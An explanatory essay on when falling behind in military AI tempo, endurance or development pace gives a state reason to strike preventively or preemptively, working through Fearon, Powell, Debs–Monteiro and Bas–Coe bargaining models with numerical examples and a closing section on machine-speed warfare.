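# When falling behind in AI speed or endurance gives a state reason to strike early

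## Speed, endurance and the two kinds of early attack

A state that expects a rival to grow stronger sometimes attacks before the rival has finished growing. Historians and political scientists have long studied this behaviour in connection with armies, industrial growth and nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer possible cause. Armed forces use AI to find targets and plan strikes, and the systems are improving quickly. A state that adopts them late may come to think that its chances in a war are better now than they will be later.

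In a hypothetical case, two hostile neighbours, A and B, each need about 24 hours to find a target, decide to hit it, strike it and check the result. Within a year B will have an AI planning system that cuts this to six hours, and A has nothing comparable on the way. A's generals put their chance of winning a war at one in two today and one in three once B's system is running. B has made no threats. Whether A has a reason to attack now depends not only on these odds but also on how long B can keep up the faster pace, whether A will catch up later, and what B could still do to A after losing the opening battle.

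### Tempo and endurance

Operational tempo is the rate at which a force completes cycles of finding, deciding, acting and assessing. In the example, B's tempo rises from one cycle a day to four, while A's stays at one. The U.S. Army's operations field manual, *FM 3-0* (2022), treats tempo as a comparison: how quickly and in what rhythm a force operates, measured against its enemy. According to the manual, a force with a higher tempo can overwhelm its opponent's ability to respond and can use an opening before it closes.

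Quick targeting is only part of this. C2COE's *Speed of Relevance and Tempo in Multi-Domain Operations* (2026), a short paper from a NATO-affiliated centre on command and control, separates the speed of a single strike from the tempo of a campaign. AI already helps forces go from detecting a target to hitting it in near real time. For the commander of a campaign, though, the quality and timing of assessments matter more, and a quicker decision on its own "changes nothing". If B's staff still need a full day to learn whether yesterday's strikes worked, the six-hour system gives B much less than a fourfold advantage. (The American military term "optempo" means something else again. DVIDS's *Optempo, Perstempo* (1999), an explainer for service members, defines it by equipment use, such as aircraft flying hours and ship steaming days, so a high optempo can be a sign of wear rather than of quick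 decisions.)

Endurance is how long a force or state can keep up a given tempo before people, munitions, fuel, money or computing power run short. The U.S. Army expects commanders to plan for it by judging realistically what tempo their troops can maintain against enemy resistance, weather and distance, and by rotating the units that lead the attack. Otherwise the force "culminates" early, meaning it can no longer continue its operation.

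A force can gain speed but lose endurance. Suppose B has 3,000 long-range missiles and fires 100 a day, one per target, so its stock lasts 30 days. If the new system finds 400 targets a day and B fires at all of them, the stock lasts seven and a half days. B could fire more slowly to save missiles, but it would then give up much of the advantage A feared. A may therefore do better to plan to survive the first week than to start the war.

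The incentive is the opposite for a state that can fight hard for only a few weeks against a rival that can fight for a year. Such a state needs to win quickly, so if it thinks war is coming, it has a reason to use all its forces at the start.

### Falling behind in the laboratory

Development pace is how fast a state's AI improves. It is separate from operational tempo, and a state may fear falling behind in either. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, distinguishes the race to develop the most advanced AI from the race to gain military power from it. Below, "leader" means the side ahead in AI-enabled tempo, endurance or development pace, and "laggard" means the side behind. A state can lead in one of these and lag in another.

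A research lead takes time to become a military advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, points out that a new military idea must go through engineering, production and training before armed forces can use it. Some leads never become military ones. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* recalls that Japan and Germany grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s, but Washington never saw their growth as a security threat because both countries had decided not to build powerful militaries.

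The most serious fears about the pace of AI development concern transformative AI, meaning AI that would change economies and military power as much as the industrial revolution did. Writers also use the terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and "superintelligence", AI that far exceeds them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to superintelligence, notes that even transformative AI would not necessarily give the leading state a decisive military advantage if it spread gradually through economies, as steam power and factories did.

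### Preemptive and preventive attack

A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes its enemy is about to attack. The standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967. A state launches a preventive attack because it would rather fight now than face a stronger rival later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, since no Iraqi attack was imminent. So was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which Kocher describes as an attempt to stop a nuclear weapons programme that turned out not to exist.

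Preemptive and preventive attacks differ in motive as well as timing. According to the political scientist Jack Levy, preemptors do not want a war but feel they have no choice, while preventers want one in the short term.

Preemptors and preventers also make different comparisons. A preemptor compares its chance of winning if it attacks first with its chance if it is attacked first. The difference is the first-strike advantage. If A would win half the time by attacking on Monday morning, but 35% of the time if B attacked then instead, the first-strike advantage is 15 percentage points. A preventer compares its chance of winning now with its chance later. In the opening example, A's chance falls from one in two to one in three over the year, and that drop would tempt A to attack early even if striking first gave no advantage on any given day. A convincing assurance that B has no attack planned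 would therefore remove A's preemptive motive but leave its preventive motive unchanged.

Writing on AI often blurs this distinction, and "preemption" there usually means prevention. This is partly because the US National Security Strategy of 2002 applied the word to strikes on threats that were not yet imminent, and the looser usage stuck. The subject matter also contributes, since a state that bombed a rival's data centre to stop it from building AGI would be acting against a weapon that did not exist yet, with no imminent attack to preempt. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, calls preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. Yet the same chapter includes a strategy labelled "protect and preempt", which covers preventive strikes on an adversary's means of attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026)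 and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) both use the stricter term, "preventive war", for a war that a state starts out of fear of a rival's AI.

Mueller's idea of a preventive attack covers missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. The targets could be laboratories, chip factories, power supplies, AI models or the people who build them. Many of these acts would fall well short of war, and some would be hard to trace, so a state that has fallen behind usually has options between invasion and doing nothing.

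In economics, "preemption" has a third use that involves no attack. A preemption game is a contest over timing in which each player gains by moving just before the other. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies it to the decision to release an AGI system before anyone has made it safe. Tan finds that even a large danger does not hold the two sides back, because the disaster would fall on both whoever caused it.

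A simplified version shows why. Let P be the value of the prize for being first, weighted by the chance of getting it, and let H be the expected harm from a disaster. Releasing first is worth P − H. Waiting while the rival releases is worth −H, since the second mover gets almost nothing and suffers the same disaster. H is the same either way, so each player releases whenever P is above zero, even if H is far larger. Raising H only widens the range of cases in which players go ahead at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

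The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will release its system anyway. If the rival would also wait, waiting avoids H, so H no longer cancels out. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

### Windows and widening gaps

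A state has a window of opportunity when its military position is strong but it expects to weaken, and a window of vulnerability when it is exposed until its position improves. For A, the months before B's system arrives are a window of opportunity. If A's own system is due in three years, the period between the two arrivals is a window of vulnerability. The general hypothesis, given in MIT OpenCourseWare notes on the causes of war, is that greater fluctuation in states' relative power raises the risk of war. Stephen Van Evera, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), adds that windows and first-strike advantages both grow when conquest is easy.

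So a state that is behind has a reason to attack only if it expects to fall further behind. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| A's situation | Chance of winning a war this year | Chance of winning a war next year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady lag | 35% | 35% |
| Narrowing lag | 35% | 45% |
| Widening lag | 35% | 20% |
| Widening lag, no usable option | 3% | 1% |

In the first three rows, A is equally far behind today. It loses nothing by waiting if its lag is steady, and it gains by waiting if the lag is narrowing. Of these three cases, only the widening lag gives A a preventive motive it could act on. In the last row, A is also falling further behind, but an attack this year would almost certainly fail, so striking early would not help it.

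This matters for AI because a laggard may have good reason to expect its lag to shrink. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American firms reach AGI first, on the theory that China would be better at using the technology. An attack would then disrupt a plan that was working, and spying would serve them better. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes the related point that a leading state trying to reassure a laggard might need to show restraint only until the laggard's position changes.

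A state that leads in AI can also have a window of opportunity to attack. It might attack just after building AGI to keep its rivals from getting it too. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, considers both this possibility and attacks by states trying to stop a rival from building AGI first.

Why would A and B not simply make a deal? B could promise never to use its faster system against A, and both might prefer that to a war. The difficulty is a commitment problem: a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. As Kocher explains, the rising state would like to give such a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept it, but both know it will be worthless once the balance has shifted. (Formal models of bargaining work out how large and how fast the shift must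 be before war follows.)

Whether A has a usable option depends on its goal. Delaying B's AI programme by two years is a lower bar than winning a war, though *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* casts doubt on whether a state could eliminate a rival's programme at all. Nuclear weapons greatly narrow the options. If B has a secure second strike, meaning it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing any attack, A cannot attack B's vital interests without risking its own cities. If A has one, it has less to fear from falling behind, because B's faster forces still could not safely conquer it.

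The exception would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, a decisive military lead would require the AI to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Fearon thinks this is very unlikely.

Leaders make all of these judgments with poor information. Mueller argues that the actual rate of progress toward AGI matters less for stability than what decision-makers believe about it. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, explains that those beliefs could be badly wrong because outsiders can count missiles but can't easily see progress in AI, which sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. The MIT notes say something similar about first-move advantages in general, which are very rare but which states often think they see.

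### What different kinds of evidence can test

Analysts can use formal models to test whether a reason to attack follows from stated assumptions about power, costs and information, but not to learn how often those assumptions hold. Strategic analysis adds technical detail, such as whether faster targeting would expose missile launchers or submarines, but much of it concerns systems that nobody has built.

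The historical record, including the German decisions of 1914 and the Japanese decisions of 1941, is the best source on what leaders have believed about windows and whether they acted on those beliefs. However, declining states that went to war are easier to remember than those that stayed at peace. Statistical studies partly correct for this by counting both, but their measures of what leaders feared are cruder. Laboratory experiments can change the size of a power shift while holding everything else fixed, but the players risk only small sums of money. War games, and simulations in which AI models stand in for governments, are richer but harder to interpret. Of these sources, only the 2026 war in Iran shows AI-assisted planning in actual fighting. It can be used to check claims about tempo and endurance, but it is a single war and doesn't show how two closely matched rivals would behave.

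## Formal models of when a state losing ground attacks

A state that is losing ground can negotiate while it is still fairly strong, and in theory it always should. War destroys lives and property, so whatever the outcome, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that most explanations of war fail because they leave out what stopped the two governments from making such a deal.

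In his example, two players divide $100. They can agree on a split or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose A wins a war with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B. Both sides then prefer any division that gives A more than p − c_A but less than p + c_B. The width of this bargaining range is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war.

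A shift in power changes which deals both states prefer to war, but such deals still exist. If A's chance of winning drops from 50% to 33%, A should settle for less, and B should be willing to agree. Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach a deal.

One explanation for war is that states have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If both players are certain they would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, or by hiding it to preserve a surprise. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not have corrected the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight. A government with a new AI planning system would have a similar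 problem, since a convincing demonstration would also help its rival prepare.

The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when both sides have complete information. Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and that it need not expect an attack. In the example of the hypothetical neighbours A and B, B could use its faster forces to extract repeated concessions without fighting, so a promise never to attack would not reassure A. A has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than give in to larger demands, its bargaining position would not decline and it would have no reason to attack now. The rising state might avoid war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Thomas Chadefaux later developed this idea into a model of bargaining over power itself.

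### How large a shift leads to war

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Powell was dissatisfied with explanations of war based on private information, partly because governments sometimes fight after learning more about each other. During 1939, for example, Britain grew surer of Hitler's aims and less willing to accommodate them. He therefore assumed that each side knows the other's strength and asked when bargaining would still fail.

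In his model, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, say every year, forever. They discount future prizes by a factor β per period, so at β = 0.95 a prize next year is worth 95% of the same prize today. The whole stream of prizes is worth V = 1/(1 − β), which is 20 at β = 0.95. Each state can go to war at any time to lock in a share of the stream. Let M₁ be what the leader can secure by force today, M₂ what the laggard can secure by force today, and M₁′ what the leader will be able to secure by force next period.

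The argument takes four steps.

1. To keep the peace, a bargain must be worth at least M₂ to the laggard, because the laggard can get that much by attacking.
2. In the current period, the leader can hand over the entire prize, worth 1, but no more.
3. From next period on, the leader will never accept less than M₁′, because it could get that much by force. At most V − M₁′ is left for the laggard, and today that is worth β(V − M₁′).
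4. The laggard therefore attacks if M₂ > 1 + β(V − M₁′).

Since 1 + βV equals V, the last line becomes

βM₁′ − M₁ > V − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side is the growth, over one period, in what the leader can take by force. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the value left after each side has received what it could get by fighting. War destroys this surplus, so the laggard attacks when the growth in what the leader can take exceeds the surplus. The leader would like to give the laggard enough to prevent the attack, but it would have to give most of it later, when it would be strong enough to refuse.

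To put numbers in, suppose the leader wins a war with probability p, the winner takes the whole stream, and fighting destroys a share d of it. The leader can then secure p(1 − d)/(1 − β) by force, and the laggard (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − β). If the leader's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, and the two states are very patient (β close to 1), Powell's condition reduces to

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a fifth of the value at stake, d is 0.2 and the shift must exceed 0.25. For A, whose odds will drop from one in two to one in three, Δ is only about 0.17. A would have a purely preventive reason to attack only if it expected war to destroy less than a seventh of the value at stake.

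### Adding a reward for striking first

Fearon compares the preemptive case to two gunslingers. Each would like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep a truce. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who keeps the truce may be killed before the next round.

Powell shows that this is the same problem as prevention, on a shorter timescale. Suppose a state wins with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if its rival attacks, so that the first-strike advantage is 2f. A state that chooses to keep talking gives its rival the chance to go first, and that choice itself moves the odds against it by 2f. For patient states, no peaceful division can hold if

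2f(1 − d) > d.

When d is 0.2, f must exceed 0.125, a first-strike advantage of 25 percentage points. A's advantage was 15 points, so it would not lead to war on its own either.

However, the two effects add up. If the leader will win more often and be able to choose when to attack, Powell's condition becomes (Δ + 2f)(1 − d) > d. A's expected fall of 17 points and its first-strike advantage of 15 points total about 32, well over the threshold of 25. A government that considered its preventive and preemptive motives separately could wrongly conclude that an attack was not justified.

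Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war on its own. If the advantage were big enough to rule out every bargain, states with the same weapons could not have been at peace the year before. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the value of moving first, he finds none of them reasoning that one side was bound to attack no matter how they resolved the dispute. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of workable deals and so makes other problems, such as bluffing, more dangerous. His objection is weaker when the advantage is new, because peace under older weapons is poor evidence of what will happen under faster ones.

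### Where tempo and endurance enter

A gap in tempo raises f if the faster side can do decisive damage before the slower side reacts. If the gap is also growing, it raises Δ. Not every kind of speed has these effects. Fearon distinguishes three meanings of "offensive advantage," and only the first creates a commitment problem. In the first, a state is more likely to win if it attacks than if it defends. In the second, the attacker suffers smaller losses from fighting, which narrows the range of deals without making them unenforceable. In the third, total victory and total defeat both become more likely and stalemate less likely, which can make war less attractive to a government that cares most about survival. An AI system that shortened wars but left the attacker's odds unchanged would not increase f.

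Faster operations might well change d, however, and the thresholds are sensitive to d. If f is 0.10 and d is 0.20, a first strike gains 0.16 and war wastes 0.20, so peace can hold. If faster operations also made war less wasteful and d fell to 0.15, a first strike would gain 0.17, more than the 0.15 wasted, and peace could not hold.

*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) gives a reason to expect d to fall as f rises. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less damaging. States in the model do worst at intermediate levels of offensive advantage, where they must arm heavily to deter each other. So a technology that makes war more likely does not necessarily make states worse off overall.

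Endurance affects both the odds of winning and how much the war destroys. If B can keep fighting for a year and A for only six weeks, a longer war raises B's chance of winning, and it also destroys more. Suppose A expects its own chance of winning to fall by 0.3. If it expects the war to be decided within a month and puts d at 0.1, the fall is nearly three times what would justify an attack. If it expects a long war and puts d at 0.4, the fall is less than half of what would justify one. A's decision to attack could therefore depend on how long it thinks the war would last, even against the same rival.

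Financial exhaustion can also lead to war. In Powell's model, a state may attack to avoid paying for deterrence indefinitely, even if the balance of power isn't shifting. If two patient states together spend a larger share of their resources on arms than a war would destroy, at least one of them would rather fight, because victory would let it stop paying. If war would destroy 20% of their joint resources (d = 0.2), combined military spending of 21% would be enough. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war", or into some form of dictatorship. A laggard that could match a rival's AI-enabled forces only by spending more each year might face the same choice, even if its odds of winning never changed.

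### Fast declines and slow ones

The condition Δ(1 − d) > d applies to extremely patient states. For less patient states, the length of the decline matters too, because a slow decline gives the leader more time to make concessions.

Suppose a laggard's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If the laggard attacks now, it expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of the prize in every period. Once its chance has fallen to 0.1, the leader can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from war, which leaves at most 0.28 for the laggard. In each period before then, the leader can offer up to the whole prize. If the fall takes one period, the laggard gets at most 1 now and 0.28 in every later period. If it takes three, with the laggard's chance dropping by 0.1 each period, the laggard can get the whole prize three times before its share drops to 0.28. The table gives the total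 value of each course today.

| Discount factor | Attack now | Wait, if the fall takes one period | Wait, if the fall takes three periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.40 | 6.32 | 7.65 |
| 0.99 | 32.00 | 28.72 | 30.14 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the laggard narrowly prefers to attack if its fall is sudden and accepts a bargain if it is gradual. At 0.99, it attacks in both cases. It then cares almost as much about the distant future as about today, so two extra periods of generous payments don't make up for a permanently smaller share.

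In the gradual case, each step lowers the laggard's odds by 0.1, and 0.1 × 0.8 is 0.08, far below the 0.2 that war would waste. But the total fall is 0.3, and 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24, which exceeds 0.2. Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) makes the general point that slow shifts can lead to war if they go on for long enough, even when no single period meets Powell's condition for war. Powell's phrase "large, rapid shifts" is therefore too narrow a description of the danger. A government that watched only for sudden jumps in a rival's military AI could miss a steady decline in its own position that gives its generals a reason to act.

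In this example, the laggard accepts a bargain if its decline takes at least two periods at a discount factor of 0.95, six at 0.99, and 58 at 0.999. A state that discounts the future by 5% a year would settle if the decline took a little over 13 months, while one that discounts it by 1% would need nearly six years. The speed of the shift thus matters less the more patient the states are. Slowing a rival's progress by a few months might change the decision of a president thinking about the next election, but have little effect on a government thinking about national survival.

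### Two limits on the incentive

The formula for patient states also shows which laggards should not attack. A state's chance of winning can't fall below zero, so Δ can't be larger than the chance it has today. Since Δ must exceed d/(1 − d), a laggard whose chance today is below that figure gains nothing by striking, however bleak its future. This is because even a leader certain of victory would lose a share d of the prize by fighting, and would be no worse off leaving that share to the laggard in peace. With d at 0.2, a laggard with a 20% chance of winning would get 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 per period from an attack, and could have 0.2 without one.

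The other limit is how destructive war is. When d reaches one half, the required shift is 1, from certain victory to certain defeat. If war destroys more than half of the value at stake, no shift or first-strike advantage justifies it. A war that ended in large-scale nuclear retaliation would destroy far more than that.

| Share of value destroyed by war (d) | Fall in odds needed for attack, and lowest present odds at which attack can pay | First-strike advantage needed (2f), if there is no other shift |
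|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 0.1 | 11 points | 11 points |
| 0.2 | 25 points | 25 points |
| 0.3 | 43 points | 43 points |
| 0.4 | 67 points | 67 points |
| 0.5 | 100 points | 100 points |

The share d depends on the stakes as well as the damage. Fearon notes of his own cost terms that if two states have little to gain from beating each other, the costs of war are relatively large even when the fighting does little harm. A border skirmish over a worthless island could therefore have a d above one half, while a war over control of a transformative technology might have a low d, at least to leaders who believed that everything else depended on that technology.

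Both limits assume, in favour of peace, that the leader will leave the laggard everything it can spare. If the leader instead dictates terms once it is strong, it will offer only what the laggard could get by fighting. In the worked example, that is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 per period instead of 0.28. With a sudden fall and a discount factor of 0.95, waiting is then worth at most 2.52, against 6.40 for attacking. Powell also finds that the risk of war depends on who holds the bargaining power, in a model where states bargain over territory that affects who would win, such as a mountain pass. A sudden jump of any size can lead to war between patient states if the side gaining ground holds all the bargaining power, but the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) if the side losing ground holds it.

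The figures in the table are the smallest shifts that make war unavoidable in the model. Smaller shifts are safe only if the leader is generous or the laggard has some other source of leverage. Very weak laggards still have little reason to fight. In the example, a state with a 3% chance of victory would value an attack at 0.48, which is less than the prize in a single period, so a leader could buy it off at once.

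### When the rival chooses whether to arm

Powell's model of prevention treats the leading state's growth as something that happens without its choosing, as economic growth might. But a government chooses to build military AI, and can consider beforehand whether doing so will get it attacked. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models arming as such a choice, one that other states can observe only imperfectly.

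In the two-period version of the model, one state, the target, can arm at a cost k, and its weapons will be ready in the second period. The other state, the deterrer, receives a warning with probability s if the target has started to arm, and no warning if it has not. The deterrer then decides whether to attack. An attack wastes some value in the first period but stops the target from arming.

If the deterrer could see everything, there would be no war over the programme. The target would know that starting a large enough programme would bring an attack, so it wouldn't start one. When a programme might escape notice, the target may gamble on arming. It would always do so if the deterrer never attacked without seeing signs of a programme, but would have no reason to spend the money if the deterrer always attacked. In equilibrium, both sides therefore act unpredictably, with the target sometimes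 arming and the deterrer sometimes attacking without having seen any signs of a programme.

To apply their formulas, suppose an attack wastes 0.2 of the first period's prize, arming would raise what the target could secure by force in the second period by 0.4, the programme costs 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the deterrer detects half of all programmes, war breaks out about 66% of the time, and in 22% of those wars the target was not arming. If it detects 70%, war still breaks out 61% of the time, but the target was not arming in only 4% of those wars. Above a detection rate of roughly 74%, arming is no longer worth the risk, so the target stops arming and the probability of war falls to zero.

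Debs and Monteiro prove that better detection lowers both the probability of preventive war and the share of such wars that are mistakes. These gains may be very uneven. In the example, much better intelligence made war only slightly less likely until it was good enough to deter the programme altogether, but it prevented most attacks on innocent states well before that point.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, unlike Powell's, a large shift in power does not lead to war if the rival chooses it and the other side can see the choice. Sarah Kreps observes that outsiders can't easily see progress in AI, and in this model that is therefore more worrying than the size of any lead. The model deals with doubt about whether a programme exists, though. Rival governments today know that the other side is developing AI, but not how far it has got or what it will do for the armed forces, so the result applies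 best to secret military projects.

### Guessing how close a rival is

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe built models around uncertainty about progress. *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) assumes that both sides know a rival is trying to acquire a new military technology, and in each period it succeeds with some probability λ. The two sides cannot prevent this by agreement because neither could check that the other was keeping its word.

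Suppose that A has the technology and B does not. A wins a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ once B has it too, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B in every period afterwards. A attacks if

λ × β/(1 − β) × [(p₁ − p₂) − (c_A + c_B)] > 1 − p₁ + c_A.

The left side is the long-run benefit of stopping B, weighted by the chance that B is about to succeed. The right side is what A gives up today by fighting, since B would hand A the entire prize this period to avoid a war. War is worthwhile for A only if the shift is larger than the total cost of fighting, as in Powell's model, and is also likely enough to come soon. If A's chance of winning would drop from 0.8 to 0.5 and war costs each side 0.1 per period, A attacks when B's chance of success exceeds 16% per period at a discount factor of 0.95, or 3% at 0.99. Below those thresholds, A does not attack, though it would certainly fight to prevent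 the same shift if it were due next period.

A rival's chance of success usually grows as its programme advances, and Bas and Coe prove that A's reason to attack grows with that chance. A may do best to delay the losses of war by watching and waiting until B seems close. But B may get lucky and succeed while A is still waiting. Bas and Coe think this helps to explain why President Truman did not attack the Soviet Union before its first nuclear test in 1949. American officials had expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer. A state's failure to strike is therefore weak evidence that it would have tolerated its rival's success, because it may have misjudged how soon that would happen.

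The model also explains why the rising side hides its progress. If A could follow every step, it would know when B was one period from success, and would have the strongest reason to attack then. If A sees nothing, it can't tell which of many dates is the right one, and no single date looks urgent, so secrecy protects B, at least for a time. Uncertainty about progress can therefore restrain the side that is losing ground, although in Debs and Monteiro's model uncertainty about whether a programme exists can provoke that side to attack. B can't reassure A by claiming to be far from success, because it would make that claim whether or not it was true. Thorough inspections could help, but only if B really is far from success.

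Bas and Coe also find that war can break out before either side has the technology. Suppose two states, A and B, are evenly matched, and whichever acquires the technology alone would win a war 80% of the time. If A has a 10% chance of getting it next period and B has a 40% chance, A should expect its chance of winning to fall by nine percentage points. If they were equally likely to get it, A would expect no change. Attacking makes sense for A if the race is lopsided enough, especially if A also expects a war once one of them succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.95 and war costs of 0.05 per side, A would attack immediately in this example.

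In Fearon's model, by contrast, power shifts in only one direction, so the declining state fears a bad peace but has no reason to fear a later war. Here power can shift in either direction, so each side may expect the other to attack at some point. Bas and Coe add, however, that early war becomes less likely if the two sides can't predict which technology is coming next or whom it will favour. Governments that disagree about what advanced AI will do are arguably in that position now, and growing agreement about its military value could make early war between them more likely.

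The 2012 model treats the rival's attempt as a given. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016), the rival chooses whether to invest, and its programme must pass through an early stage and an advanced stage. The observing state gets occasional reports about which stage the programme has reached. If a report shows that it is still in the early stage, the observer can wait. As periods pass without a report, the observer becomes more suspicious, and past a certain point it attacks.

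The appendix by Bas and Coe gives a formula for this suspicion. Let ε be the chance per period that the programme moves from the early to the advanced stage, and λ the chance that an advanced programme produces a weapon. After i silent periods, the probability that the programme is advanced equals

S/[(1 − ε)ⁱ + S], where S is the sum of ε(1 − ε)ⁱ⁻ʲ(1 − λ)ʲ for j from 1 to i.

If ε is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, the estimate is 18% after one silent period, 43% after three, 59% after five and 80% after ten, and it approaches certainty as the silence continues. If the final stage is quicker, with ε at 0.1 and λ at 0.2, the estimate never passes 44%, because an advanced programme would probably have produced a weapon by then. So an observer should be most alarmed by a lack of news when the last step is slow, and silence may never justify an attack when the last step is fast. This inference depends on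 Bas and Coe's assumption that the observer finds out promptly once the rival has succeeded. A test explosion would reveal a nuclear weapon, but a laboratory could keep an AI breakthrough secret for months.

Chance strongly affects outcomes in this model. A programme may succeed by surprise, or an observer may attack one that is still at an early stage. Bas and Coe report that the model fits the history of nuclear programmes, in which a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of that progress explain most of what happened between states building a bomb and states that might have attacked them.

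They also find that efforts to delay a programme or monitor it better can encourage the rival to pursue it. Sabotage, for example, lowers the programme's chance of success in any one period. If that chance falls below the level at which the observer would attack, the rival can continue safely. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a Chicago Policy Review summary of the research, lists missile defence and the ability to launch preventive attacks among the measures that can backfire, and notes that a policy which discourages one state may encourage another.

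In a later paper on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe conclude that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would follow without one, and that it is most likely early in the rival's weapons programme or when the programme seems close to success. A late deal must be more generous because the rival has more to give up, so a rival that expects such an offer will turn down an early one and keep building.

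## How machine-speed warfare changes the reward for striking first

In Powell's model, the modeller chooses the size of the first-strike advantage, but in a real war it depends on how much an attacker can destroy before the defender reacts. AI could change that by making one side faster. The political scientist Michael Horowitz made an early version of this argument in *When Speed Kills*, a 2019 article on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human input. He concentrated on how these weapons speed up operations and reduce human control over battlefield choices, according to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk by the research centre GovAI. Speed does not reliably help the side that has it. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory.

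### What a faster rival can do

A faster rival might disarm the slower side before it can respond. Suppose state A keeps 100 mobile missile launchers in garages and needs 12 hours to move them out. If its rival, B, can hit 100 targets in 24 hours, it destroys about 50 launchers before the rest leave. If a new planning system lets B hit 100 targets in six hours, it can destroy them all. A starts with 100 launchers in both cases, but in the second it can't count on any surviving the first day. These rates are invented; the 2026 war in Iran provides some real ones.

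In a conventional war, destroying 80 launchers might be enough for B to win, so it would not need a perfect result. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of China using AI-enhanced targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles.

Shorter warning matters earlier, while the slower side still doesn't know whether an attack is coming. Suppose A's leaders think there is a probability q that B is about to strike. If they wait and B does strike, A loses L more than it would have lost by moving first. If they attack and B had no such plan, they have started a needless war that costs A an amount W. Attacking is the better gamble only if

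qL > (1 − q)W, or q > W/(W + L).

With W at 100 and L at 10, A should attack only if it is at least 91% sure. If a faster rival raises L to 50, the threshold falls to 67%. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI can also reduce the pressure to strike first. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to check whether the alarm is real.

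When autonomous weapons face each other, there may be no time to check for errors. In *Speed kills!* (2016), Altmann and Sauer describe two opposing swarms that must each fire before being destroyed, so a sensor error could set off an attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), they argue that such weapons make crises less stable and escalation more likely.

A third danger for the slower side is never recovering from the first strike. If A needs two of its 24-hour cycles to reorganise, a rival with the same cycle can strike twice in those 48 hours, and a rival with a six-hour cycle can strike eight times if it has the munitions. Horowitz thinks leaders may fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. But he notes that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, so even a rapid defeat need not undermine deterrence.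 The problem is harder where conventional and nuclear forces share command networks, because a conventional attack could disable both forces.

The effects described so far make B's first strike more dangerous to A. Whether A gains by striking first also depends on how well B recovers from a surprise attack. Before B had its new system, A's chance of winning was 15 percentage points higher if it attacked first than if it was attacked. Suppose the system leaves A with a 40% chance of winning if it attacks and 15% if it is attacked. A's first-strike advantage grows to 25 points. But if the system also helps B regroup after being hit, A's chances might be 20% and 15%, an advantage of only five points. A would be weaker than before but have less reason to strike first in a crisis. A would gain most from striking first if B's speed depended on a few targets A could hit, such as satellites, data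 centres or communication cables.

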